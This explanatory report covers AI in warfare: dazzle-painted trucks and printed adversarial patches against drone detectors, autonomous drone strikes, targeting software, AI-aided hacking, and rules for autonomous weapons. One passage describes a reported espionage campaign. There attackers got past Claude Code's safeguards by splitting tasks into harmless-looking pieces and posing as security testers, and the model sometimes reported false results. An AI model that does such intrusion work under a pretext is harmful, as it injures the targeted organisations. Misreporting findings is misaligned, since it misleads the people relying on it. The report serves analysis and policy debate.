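In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks in black-and-white or green-and-white patterns began circulating on social media. In *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, Newdick (2026) identified Ural and KAMAZ trucks with at least two designs, one of roughly straight zebra stripes and one of leaf-like swirls. The paint covered most of the outside, including the wheels and tyres. Ukraine was then expanding its drone strikes on supply routes far behind the front.

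The patterns resemble the "dazzle" paint that the Royal Navy adopted in 1917, but the similarity is partly superficial. Dazzle made it harder for a submarine officer to judge a ship's range and course through a periscope. United24 Media, citing the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, reports that target-recognition software does not rely on either.

Pro-Russian military bloggers wrote that the zebra stripes painted on Russian trucks were meant to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 report. Outside experts reached the same conclusion, though nobody has published a Russian order that explains the paint. In Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*, Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy explains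 that a model learns to associate shape, texture, markings and colour with each type of vehicle. Russian vehicles share a few standard colour schemes, so the model probably comes to rely partly on these. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin says the paint puts the trucks out of distribution, because they no longer resemble the training pictures.

Zebra stripes on trucks could plausibly confuse a drone's machine vision, but nobody has publicly measured whether they do. A useful test would compare how often the same drones detect striped and plain trucks on similar roads. Without such a test, a lower loss rate among striped trucks would prove little, since their drivers might also use quieter routes or travel at night. The effect probably also differs between drones. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a comment from a British defence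 think tank, lists the quality of the sensors, the sophistication of the algorithms and the use of thermal cameras among the relevant factors.

The stripes also make a truck far more conspicuous to people. Newdick concludes that they are useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a drone's camera, and that they are probably meant to defeat the automatic search for targets rather than the final approach.

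### Patterns computed against a model

The tyres and stripes differ from the adversarial examples most researchers study because, as far as anyone knows, no one computed them from a model's gradients. Whoever lays the tyres or paints the stripes needs no access to the enemy's detector but cannot predict how well they will work. A computed pattern should be more effective, but the attacker needs the detector's parameters or a good substitute model, and the pattern must still work when printed and seen from a distance.

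An attacker who can alter the video itself can severely degrade a detector's performance. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf tested this in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), using infrared and ordinary video of nine vehicles, seven of them Soviet military types such as the T-72 tank. They computed one faint pattern to disrupt a YOLOv3 detector and laid it over every frame, changing no pixel by more than 8/255. They measured the detector by mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100% that rewards finding the objects and penalises false detections. A pattern computed only from vehicles at 1,500 metres typically reduced the score by more than 95% at other distances. A pattern computed from only two of the vehicles worked about as well against the other seven. But the attacker would have to get into the camera or its data link, which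 van Lier and colleagues consider unlikely in a well-protected military system.

A printed pattern avoids that problem but has to work when seen from the air. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), tested this for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They drove a Jeep around a rural property while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They had trained three detectors on different collections of overhead images and computed patches with full knowledge of each detector, using expectation over transformation to account for changes in apparent size.

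When the researchers inserted the patches digitally, detection fell almost to zero. Printed patches had much less effect. From a height of about 100 feet, they caused the detectors to report the Jeep as two objects, and from higher up they were useless because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. One detector often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch; an unfamiliar landscape can cause errors without an attacker.

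Zhang and colleagues estimate that hiding an object from a distant surveillance aircraft might take a patch the size of a football field. They add that even an attack that worked in 99% of frames would expose the object about once every 3.3 seconds in 30-frame-per-second video. As with road signs, this calculation assumes that errors in neighbouring frames are independent, which they rarely are. The team studied only attempts to hide objects, so its conclusion that such attacks pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies does not extend to decoys.

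### Two studies of printed patches from 2026

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report stronger effects. They attacked a YOLOv3 detector whose parameters they knew, using either a patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof or three 3.2-metre strips on the ground around it. They optimised each pattern to lower the detector's highest objectness score, with penalties for unprintable colours and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The table gives results for digitally inserted patches, with unoptimised random patterns as controls.

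| Patch | Detector's mAP | Average fall in objectness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | – |
| Random pattern on the roof | 20.0% | 29.1% |
| Computed pattern on the roof | 6.0% | 72.6% |
| Random strips around the car | 27.3% | 20.7% |
| Computed strips around the car | 7.5% | 85.5% |

The computed patterns lowered mAP the most, but a random pattern on the roof lowered it about 70% as much as a computed one. This gives some indirect support to the idea behind the striped trucks, at least for a detector that was not trained on such patterns.

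Outdoors, the roof patch worked better than the strips, probably because it moves with the car and stays in view. Viewed from about 40 metres up, it reduced the average objectness score to 20–34% of its normal value. The strips reduced the score to 43% in one test and 75% in another. Viewed from a drone at about 60 metres, the roof patch reduced it to 21%, 51% and 75%. The abstract includes only the roof patch's range at 40 metres.

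These are ratios of confidence, not detection rates. If a car normally scores 0.9, a fall to 75% of that leaves 0.67, which would still pass a threshold of 0.5. Woo and Lee credit their table of outdoor results to a 2022 paper by Du and others, so the measurements may not be new. They conclude that simulating rain, fog and snow while computing the pattern did not help. This is true of the objectness score, but it did lower mAP, from 7.5% to 4.9% for the strips.

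Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, examined the effect of distance more closely. They designed stickers for the flat top surface of a vehicle, using only colours they had measured from their own printer. When one pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a sticker two metres wide is only about 36 pixels across. A design with 256 cells across that width has about seven cells across each pixel, so the camera averages them together and the detail is lost.

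The attack was tested in simulation with a camera pointing almost straight down. Against one image-segmentation model, which labels each pixel instead of drawing boxes, it succeeded 69% of the time at 19–30 metres, 18% at 30–40 metres and under 4% above 50 metres. It barely worked at any distance against four detectors that draw boxes. Its success rate against them was at most 2.6 percentage points higher than that of a control sticker of the same size, and between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success came from putting an object on the vehicle.

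The researchers then printed the stickers at small scale and photographed them on two die-cast toy vehicles. None of the 21 attacks within the simulated range of heights succeeded. With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133), which is above the simulated rate of 12.1%. Shrestha and colleagues therefore do not claim that the attack fails in practice, and they warn against applying the 13.3% limit to full-sized vehicles outdoors.

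The studies disagree on a maximum height, which is to be expected because the number of pixels the pattern covers is what matters, and that also depends on the lens, the camera and the size of the print. Broad stripes painted all over a truck should remain visible from much farther away than the fine details of a sticker on its roof. Crude patterns may therefore suit the battlefield better than computed ones, even though they exploit the detector less precisely.

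Zhang and colleagues found something similar with sound. A system's accuracy at identifying speakers fell from 82% to 70% under a computed attack, to 56% when they added static, and to 32% when they slightly reduced the recording's sampling rate. The comparison somewhat favours the crude methods, because the computed attack was designed for speech-to-text software.

### Retraining and the race to adapt

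A developer who obtains pictures of a new paint scheme can add them to the training data. In Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Humphreys estimates that this takes thousands of images, and that the other side can then change the paint and restart the cycle. In *Zebra Trucks*, a report for Radio Free Europe, Chapple likewise expects any vivid pattern to work only for a short time. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology platform, said that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and that Ukrainian developers adjust their systems in response.

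The advantage depends on which side adapts faster. Suppose one army changes its paint every T days and the other needs R days to collect pictures, retrain and update its drones. If each new scheme works until the update arrives, the paint is effective R/T of the time. With monthly repainting and a one-week update, the trucks are protected about a quarter of the time. If the update takes six months, each scheme is replaced before the drones can recognise it. Moore used the six-month delay as an example when she argued that soldiers close to the fighting should themselves be able to label new pictures and have a model retrained.

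Noticing an attack may take longer than fixing the software. Zhang and colleagues expect an update to take hours once developers have a countermeasure, but say that discovering an attack depends partly on luck. A drone that fails to recognise a truck usually reports nothing, so its operators may not know that it missed one.

Retraining can also make painted vehicles easier to find. Newdick points out that nothing else on the battlefield looks like a zebra-striped truck, so a developer could teach drones to look for the stripes. It is less clear whether software could cope with an endless supply of new patterns, since the Go program KataGo remained vulnerable to new versions of the ring attack.

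### Other sensors and human operators

A thermal camera records heat, so paint that changes only a truck's visible colour should make little difference to the image. Defense Express considers thermal sensors unaffected, while Newdick says only that infrared sensors may not have trouble with the patterns, especially at longer wavelengths. However, the digital pattern that van Lier and colleagues computed worked on infrared video, so thermal cameras are not immune to every attack.

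Radar gives another independent view of a target. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, adding the bright reflection of a one-foot metal corner reflector to radar images of vehicles cut a detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%. After retraining on such images, the detector scored 56%. A reflector would also draw attention to the place where someone was trying to hide something.

Combining sensors helps only if the software combines them sensibly. The RAND team cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car carried a camera, radar and a laser range-finder, but its software reclassified her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash, discarding the record of her movement each time. By the team's account, two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. A better system tracks an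 object's position even while its label is uncertain.

Stripes seldom fool people, and most battlefield drones still have a human operator. According to Euromaidan Press, operators of the American-made Hornet attack drone can confirm or change targets that the software has picked out, and Brave1 says that a human always authorises a strike. Human review protects civilians from some false detections if the operator has enough time and a clear enough picture. It helps less with missed targets if the operator looks only at what the software has flagged. One person may also supervise several Hornets at once. Cummings doubts that people can meaningfully oversee weapons that move faster than humans can react, and concludes that the weapons must be checked before deployment.

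### GARD and SABER

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded two programmes on these weaknesses. It announced one of them, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), in 2019. GARD's researchers worked on the theory of adversarial examples, on defences against several kinds of attack at once, and on better tests. The main public results are tools. Armory runs attacks and defences under repeatable conditions, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that IBM started earlier, supplies many of the attacks. A data set called APRICOT contains more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places. In 2024, DARPA began transferring GARD's work to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The programme made defences easier to test but did not produce one that works in general.

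In 2025, DARPA announced SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a programme focused on complete military systems. It is meant to create a team that attacks ground vehicles and drones in realistic exercises, combining physical deception with electronic warfare, cyberattacks and adversarial examples. This addresses the main gap in the studies above, which tested detectors rather than weapons. The announcement included no results, and the military would have good reason to keep any success rates secret.

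### Whether fragility restrains the use of autonomous weapons

Commanders have reasons to avoid a weapon that an enemy can defeat with a little paint, because it wastes ammunition and soldiers who have seen it fail may stop trusting it. Moore warned that armies could spend "inordinate amounts of time on computer vision with very little to gain". If recognition software had to work nearly every time to be useful, its fragility would be a strong argument for keeping people in charge of choosing targets.

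Cheap drones weaken this argument. If a drone costs a small fraction of what a truck and its cargo are worth, an attacker can accept many misses, as artillery crews do. The reported response to the paint in Ukraine has been to update the drones' software rather than withdraw them. In *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), Radionavigation Laboratory expects both AI targeting and the tricks against it to become more common.

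The two kinds of error also harm different people. A missed truck hurts the army that launched the drone, so the army has a direct incentive to fix the problem, whereas mistaking a civilian vehicle for a truck mainly hurts the people inside it. Suppose that, on the road with 1,000 vehicles, new paint cuts detection of the 20 military trucks from 90% to 50%. The developer lowers the threshold until the drone finds 80% of them, but this raises the share of civilian vehicles mistaken for trucks from 2% to 6%. The drone now reports 16 military trucks, two fewer than before the new paint, and about 59 civilian vehicles, up from about 20.

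Teaching drones to treat stripes as proof of a hostile vehicle carries a similar danger, because anyone can paint stripes on a civilian bus. Deception by one side can therefore make the other side's weapons more dangerous to third parties, even if neither side intends it. A human check before each strike would reduce this risk, but also sacrifice some of the speed and resistance to jamming that make autonomy attractive.

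Cummings opposes a ban on AI in weapons, partly because the same technology has many civilian uses, and calls instead for physical test ranges and shared test procedures. Such tests could restrain use if armies had to show, before deploying a weapon, that its false detections stay below a set limit even when someone is trying to deceive it. Without that requirement, the fragility of machine vision will probably discourage the use of expensive weapons against well-defended targets more than the use of cheap drones on roads that civilians share.

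## How machine learning is turned into a weapon

Russian crews paint stripes on their trucks because some Ukrainian drones use machine learning to find targets. People also use language models to break into computers, and software that designs medicines can also propose poisons. In each case, a model takes over part of a job that people used to do without one. The danger depends on which part the model takes over and how hard the rest is.

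### From detection to strike

To attack a vehicle from the air, a person or machine must detect an object, identify it, decide to attack it and guide the weapon into it. Armies use machine learning at each of these four stages, and also to get the weapon to the right area.

| Use of machine learning | What the model does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation aid | Compares the camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain to keep the drone on course | Choose the target and order the strike |
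| Targeting support | Detects and identifies possible targets in video and other data | Check the suggestions and decide |
| Terminal guidance | Tracks a target and steers the drone into it | Find, identify and choose the target |
| Full autonomy | Detects, identifies, selects and attacks | Choose the area, the time and the kinds of target |

The Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon covers only full autonomy, but the same detector can assist an operator or replace one, and the difference may be a few lines of code that require the operator's approval. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that military institutions write their rules for hardware that stays the same, whereas a software update can greatly expand what a weapon does a week after delivery.

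Radio jamming is the main reason to make drones more autonomous. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small and cheap attack aircraft, watches its camera feed through goggles and steers it by radio. A jammer near the target can break the link as the drone approaches. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, describes two remedies. One is terminal guidance, which lets the drone finish the attack after it loses contact. The other is a hair-thin optical fibre that unwinds behind the drone and carries the signals, which a jammer cannot block. The fibre keeps a person in control until impact, so jamming alone does not force an army to hand the decision to software.

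Terminal guidance can also reduce the number of drones needed to hit a target. War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College, reported in October that AI had raised the strike accuracy of FPV drones from 30–50% to about 80%. At those rates, an army needs an average of about 1.25 drones per hit, down from 2–3.3.

### The state of autonomy in mid-2025

In June 2025, neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones on a large scale, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Both sides mostly had machine vision, in which the drone stores a picture of a target the operator has picked and follows that target even if it moves.

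Machine-vision guidance often worked badly. Russia introduced it with the Lancet-3 attack drone in 2023. In footage published in January 2024, a Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested the technology for almost two years still called it "raw" in May 2025. Terminal guidance normally worked on long-range fixed-wing drones, but the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres, and the drones had trouble following moving targets. Both armies turned to fibre-optic drones instead. The 80% accuracy reported in October 2025 may therefore apply only to the best systems or favourable conditions.

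A few experimental drones went further. In May 2025, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert described a group of six Russian drones with differently coloured wings so that they could recognise one another. They reportedly navigated by the terrain, selected their own targets and needed no operator to approve the strike. Russia was launching 30 to 50 of them a day, while Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, or over 6,500 a day, by Molloy's figures. Ukraine was testing a "mothership" that could carry two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres and, according to its developers, find and strike targets on its own. The Institute considered it unclear how effective or autonomous such motherships really were.

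### Reports of strikes without an operator

A year later, people still controlled most attacks. *Ukraine's Drone War*, a Hudson Institute report by Kasapoğlu that covers events up to June 2026, finds that a human operator usually flies or supervises the drone while AI helps with navigation, recognition or the final approach. The main exception is the V2U, a Russian drone apparently designed to pick targets with its onboard computer. In September, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them was plausible within a few years.

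Reports of weapons attacking without an operator predate this war. In 2021, a United Nations panel described Turkish-made drones in Libya that could attack without a data link to anyone. The panel did not make clear whether the drones had killed anybody, according to Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021).

New Scientist reported a more specific claim on 10 June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that in a mid-2024 test near Chasiv Yar, ten quadcopters cut their communications, searched for targets and attacked without human approval. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), they were instructed to destroy anything in a given area. After piloted drones inspected the area, the team concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one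 truck", as quoted by Tom's Hardware.

The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. The claim comes from one man in the drone business, and drones that cut their own link send back no video that others could check. But the claim is technically plausible, because a drone that attacks anything in an area can largely skip the identification stage and so needs much simpler software than one that has to distinguish a soldier from a farmer.

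The evidence is stronger for a strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an investigation by The New York Times, which relied on Ukrainian officials and experts who examined the wreckage. The drone, a cheap Russian fixed-wing model called a Molniya, flew in a group of about six. The drones carried cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none was transmitting. The computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so the experts could see the stored terrain pictures it used for navigation. They said its code also showed which kinds of target it had been trained to recognise.

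By this account, an operator programmed the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and the software chose what to hit there, for instance propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) also reports that operators had directed the drone to a set location. The drone fits the definition of an autonomous weapon because it selected the final target itself. But the deaths may not have involved a recognition error. If the Russians sent the drone to a petrol station in a city, a person made the decision that put civilians in danger.

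The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but they cannot show whether the software chose a target or flew to fixed coordinates. That depends on the code, which only Ukraine's experts are known to have examined. The reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article did not show the one that killed the three people. Investigators were fortunate that some drones failed to explode and that the computer was unencrypted, because better-protected drones would leave much less evidence.

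Ukraine's position is somewhat inconsistent. Small Wars Journal reports that the country prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception and officially fields no weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. But Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing such systems in Crimea. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

Russia has continued to develop autonomous drones. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance. Some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, while others only navigate without satellites, so it is unclear from this description whether software chose the targets in Kyiv. Kryzhanivska also reports analysts' warnings that Russia is flying jet-powered drones by day, when they are less effective,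 to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks.

### Software that proposes targets

Targeting-support systems have probably influenced many more strikes than fully autonomous drones have. Molloy estimates that Ukrainian commanders get 86% of their targeting data from drones, which produce more video than people can watch. Ukraine's Delta system combines information from drones, satellites, fixed cameras and patrols. A linked program called Avengers searches the video for possible targets, which operators can send to the units that will attack them.

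A NATO exercise in Estonia in May 2025 gave some idea of the speed this allows. According to accounts that Kasapoğlu cites, about ten Ukrainians using Delta notionally destroyed 17 armoured vehicles and made 30 other strikes in roughly half a day. The opposing force of several thousand troops moved about without hiding, and the result reflects that failure as much as it reflects the software. The exercise also did not separate the effect of AI from that of experienced drone crews.

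The United States used AI-assisted targeting in its war with Iran. According to Small Wars Journal, the software in American practice may help to detect, identify or rank targets, but a person decides whether to attack. Critics question the value of this decision when the software works much faster than the person. In Al Jazeera's *What Do Ukraine's Robot Soldiers Mean For The Future Of Warfare*, a researcher at the University of Southern Denmark asks whether people get enough "time and space" to exercise judgement. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, adds that observers often have to rely on an army's own account of how far humans are involved.

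The dispute is sharpest over Israel's war in Gaza. Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the magazine +972, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. Some officers said they had spent around 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man.

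The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. The two accounts differ more about how people used the software's results than about what it computes, and outsiders cannot determine how the results were used without the army's records.

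If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were marked by mistake. The army did not attack everyone on the list. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review the whole list in about 26 eight-hour days. A person would formally have approved every strike, but a 20-second review could hardly catch most of the errors.

### Finding flaws to repair or exploit

Cyberattackers and defenders both begin by looking for flaws in software. Suppose a program reserves 64 bytes of memory for a user's name but never checks the name's length. A 100-byte name will overwrite 36 bytes of the data stored next to the reserved memory. A model that reads code well can detect the missing check, write an overlong name as a test and confirm that the program crashes.

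When a program crashes because it lacks a check on its input, a defender adds the check and sends users an update. An attacker tries to turn the crash into an exploit, an input that makes the program do what the attacker wants. Defenders sometimes write exploits too, because a working one proves that a flaw is dangerous and should be fixed before others. Developers therefore cannot easily train a model that can help repair flaws but can't help exploit them.

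Who searches first matters a great deal. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker's search would find 20 of them. If the defender has already found and fixed 90, and the two searches are independent, only about two of the attacker's 20 will still work. If both sides use similar models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which leaves the attacker with even fewer. However, a repair helps only the people who install it, and an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the developer fixed.

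Anthropic tried to give defenders this kind of head start in April 2026. Citing a leap in hacking ability, it gave only selected organisations access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could secure their software through a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Organisations in the programme therefore had about two months to find flaws, repair them and get users to install the updates before other defenders could use a model of this class.

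A company that announces a dangerous new ability is also advertising its product, so outside assessments are useful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Better exploitation helps attackers directly, while defenders mainly need to find flaws and can often fix them without building an exploit. Still, seven months is a modest lead, and if the trend continued, other developers' models would soon reach the same level.

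Attackers were using weaker models well before Mythos. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. They got past its safeguards by dividing the work into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to be a security company testing its clients' defences.

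Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a few decision points in each attack. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. They relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools. Claude mainly supplied labour, which let a small team attack many organisations at once.

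Anthropic has since reported on Russian operators who, according to Poda (2026) in *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine*, handed their entire espionage and weapons workflows to AI agents, including work that helped drones pick their own targets. If so, a general-purpose language model can contribute to an autonomous weapon by helping engineers write its software, even if the model never runs on the weapon itself.

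### Chemical and biological harm

Drug designers use machine learning to propose new molecules and predict their effects, including toxicity. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) reports an experiment by researchers at a small American drug-discovery company, who were preparing a talk for a Swiss conference on threats from new technology. Their software normally steered away from toxicity. When they made it favour toxicity instead, it proposed about 40,000 molecules in under six hours. Some were known chemical weapons, and the model predicted that some of the new molecules would be more toxic than those weapons.

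The researchers had never seriously considered this kind of misuse before the invitation, and they wrote the paper largely to warn colleagues.

The experiment did not produce a weapon. Nobody made any of the molecules or tested the predictions, which are less reliable for substances unlike those in the training data. Knowing a molecule's structure is a small part of making a weapon. Someone would still need laboratory skill, equipment and materials that governments may control, and would have to handle and deliver the result. A malicious group also has little need for new poisons, because dangerous ones have been known for a century. The experiment involved experienced specialists, so it revealed little about what an untrained person could do.

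A different concern is that chatbots might help untrained people produce threats that experts already know about. Early studies found little effect. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND asked teams to plan an attack on paper, some with a language model and the internet and others with only the internet. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in the plans' viability. The same year, OpenAI tested 100 biologists and biology students. Those with access to GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate and complete answers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

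Written plans do not show whether anyone could carry them out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Among those who could use language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The group with the models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty ranged from 0.74 to 2.62 times, so a model could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

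Developers have taken precautions based on the less reassuring end of that range. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help with such weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several companies took similar precautions in 2025 for the same reason. These precautions do not show that the danger exists, but they are reasonable when a single success could kill many people. The trial's participants used models from mid-2025, and the best models now are far more capable, so its results do not set an upper limit on the help a novice could get today.

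The evidence suggests a larger effect for people who already have some training. They can judge whether an answer is sensible, and they have practical problems that a good adviser might solve. None of these studies measured that effect in a laboratory.

### Access, scarce inputs and defence

The three kinds of harm differ in what an attacker still lacks after obtaining a capable model.

| | Armed drones | Cyberattack | Chemical and biological harm |
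|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use AI for it | Armies and well-supplied armed groups | States, criminals and some individuals | Mainly people with training and a laboratory |
| What is scarce | Combat data, some components | Access to the strongest models | Practical skill, materials |
| How defenders gain | Cheaper interception | Flaws found and repaired before an attack | Better detection and medicines, but slowly |

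Computing hardware is no longer a serious obstacle to building armed drones. The Nvidia modules found in Zaporizhzhia cost a few hundred dollars each. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Nvidia does not sell them in Russia, but buyers can get them through resale markets. Good training pictures are harder to obtain. According to Kasapoğlu, a company that builds drones to intercept Russia's Shahed attack drones needs thousands of labelled examples from many angles. Pictures of ground vehicles go out of date as crews add cages and camouflage. Ukraine has one of the largest collections of such data and decided in early 2026 to share it with its partners for training AI. Both armies also depend on China, which controls 80–90% of the world drone market and makes most of the magnets used in drone motors.

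A cyberattacker needs no factory and can copy software at no cost. The strongest models run on their developers' own computers, so the developers can limit access and watch for misuse, which is how Anthropic discovered the Chinese campaign. This control lasts only until somebody publishes a comparable model that anyone can download. In contrast, biological and chemical weapons require equipment and manual skill that a model cannot supply, and much of the information about them is already public.

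Defenders have the most to gain in software, because a developer can repair a flaw once and protect every user who installs the update. Air defence could benefit too. A Shahed drone costs $20,000 to $30,000, and the Western missiles used to shoot it down cost $450,000 to $3.7 million, so the defender may pay 15 to 185 times as much as the attacker. Small interceptor drones that steer themselves could close most of that gap. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, a Ukrainian deputy defence minister says some devices already have part of this ability. Targets should also be easier to identify in the air than on a road full of civilian vehicles, because Ukraine has closed its skies to civilian flights during the war.

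Defenders benefit more slowly in medicine. The software that Urbina and colleagues repurposed is meant to find treatments, and similar models may help researchers recognise an unfamiliar agent or design a vaccine. But a treatment has to pass safety tests before doctors can give it to large numbers of people, while an attacker faces no such delay.

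## Rules for autonomous weapons and the arguments behind them

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to them as it does to other weapons. It forbids attacks on civilians, and attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. It also requires commanders to take feasible precautions against such harm. Governments disagree about whether these rules are enough for weapons that select their own targets.

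Few proposals would ban all autonomous weapons. Since 2021, the Red Cross has asked states to prohibit those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people. It would restrict the rest, for example by limiting what they may target and where and for how long they may operate. Under these rules, a navy could keep a gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, but an army could not use an autonomous drone to find and attack soldiers.

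### Unreliable identification and possible gains in precision

Supporters of new rules doubt that software can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that recognising a person or an object is not enough, because the law also protects people according to what they are doing. A soldier who is surrendering may look like one who is fighting. Enemies can also disguise targets, as Russian crews try to do with striped paint. The AI company Anthropic also holds that AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

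The United States replied to such concerns in a 2018 paper for the UN's expert group, arguing that automated targeting could make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that a robot feels no fear or anger and can hold its fire for longer because it need not protect its own life. Human judgement is sometimes a low standard. In 2015, the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building held by the Taliban and killed at least 42 people.

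Comparing the accuracy of soldiers and autonomous weapons requires error rates that armies do not publish. Even with those figures, average rates would not be enough, because copies of one model share the same flaws. Suppose soldiers misidentify 4% of vehicles and a model misidentifies 2%. The model makes fewer errors until an enemy finds a pattern that makes it attack buses. Every drone running that model may then make the same mistake. Soldiers' errors are more varied, so one trick is less likely to deceive all of them.

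### Accountability and human dignity

In 2015, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued that autonomous weapons would leave an accountability gap. A war crime generally requires intent. If a commander launches a well-tested weapon and it unexpectedly attacks a school, the commander may have committed no crime, and a court cannot punish the weapon.

The US government answers that the law binds people, so whoever orders an attack must answer for it. The Red Cross agrees. "You cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law," its legal adviser Georgia Hinds says in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), adding that the commander remains responsible. The accountability gap therefore concerns proof and punishment more than legal duty. A state still owes compensation for its unlawful attacks, but to convict a commander, a prosecutor would have to show what that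 commander knew about the software. Requiring armies to test weapons and keep records of each strike would make that easier.

Hinds also makes a moral objection, that an algorithm should not determine who lives and who dies, however well it works. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who later worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, pointed out in 2016 that people killed by ordinary weapons often die without dignity too. An artillery crew, for example, may never see the people it kills. Those who object on grounds of dignity can accept this and still insist that a human should make the decision. Better accuracy would not resolve their objection, which is why the Red Cross wants to prohibit weapons that target people but only restrict many of those that target objects.

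### Escalation and proliferation

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, has warned of a "flash war", in which two armies' machines might react to each other and exchange fire before any officer could intervene. He compares it to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped to send American share prices down and up again within about half an hour.

A simple model shows why the strength of the reaction matters. If each attack provokes an average of r automatic attacks in return, and r is below 1, one mistaken shot leads to an expected total of

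1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

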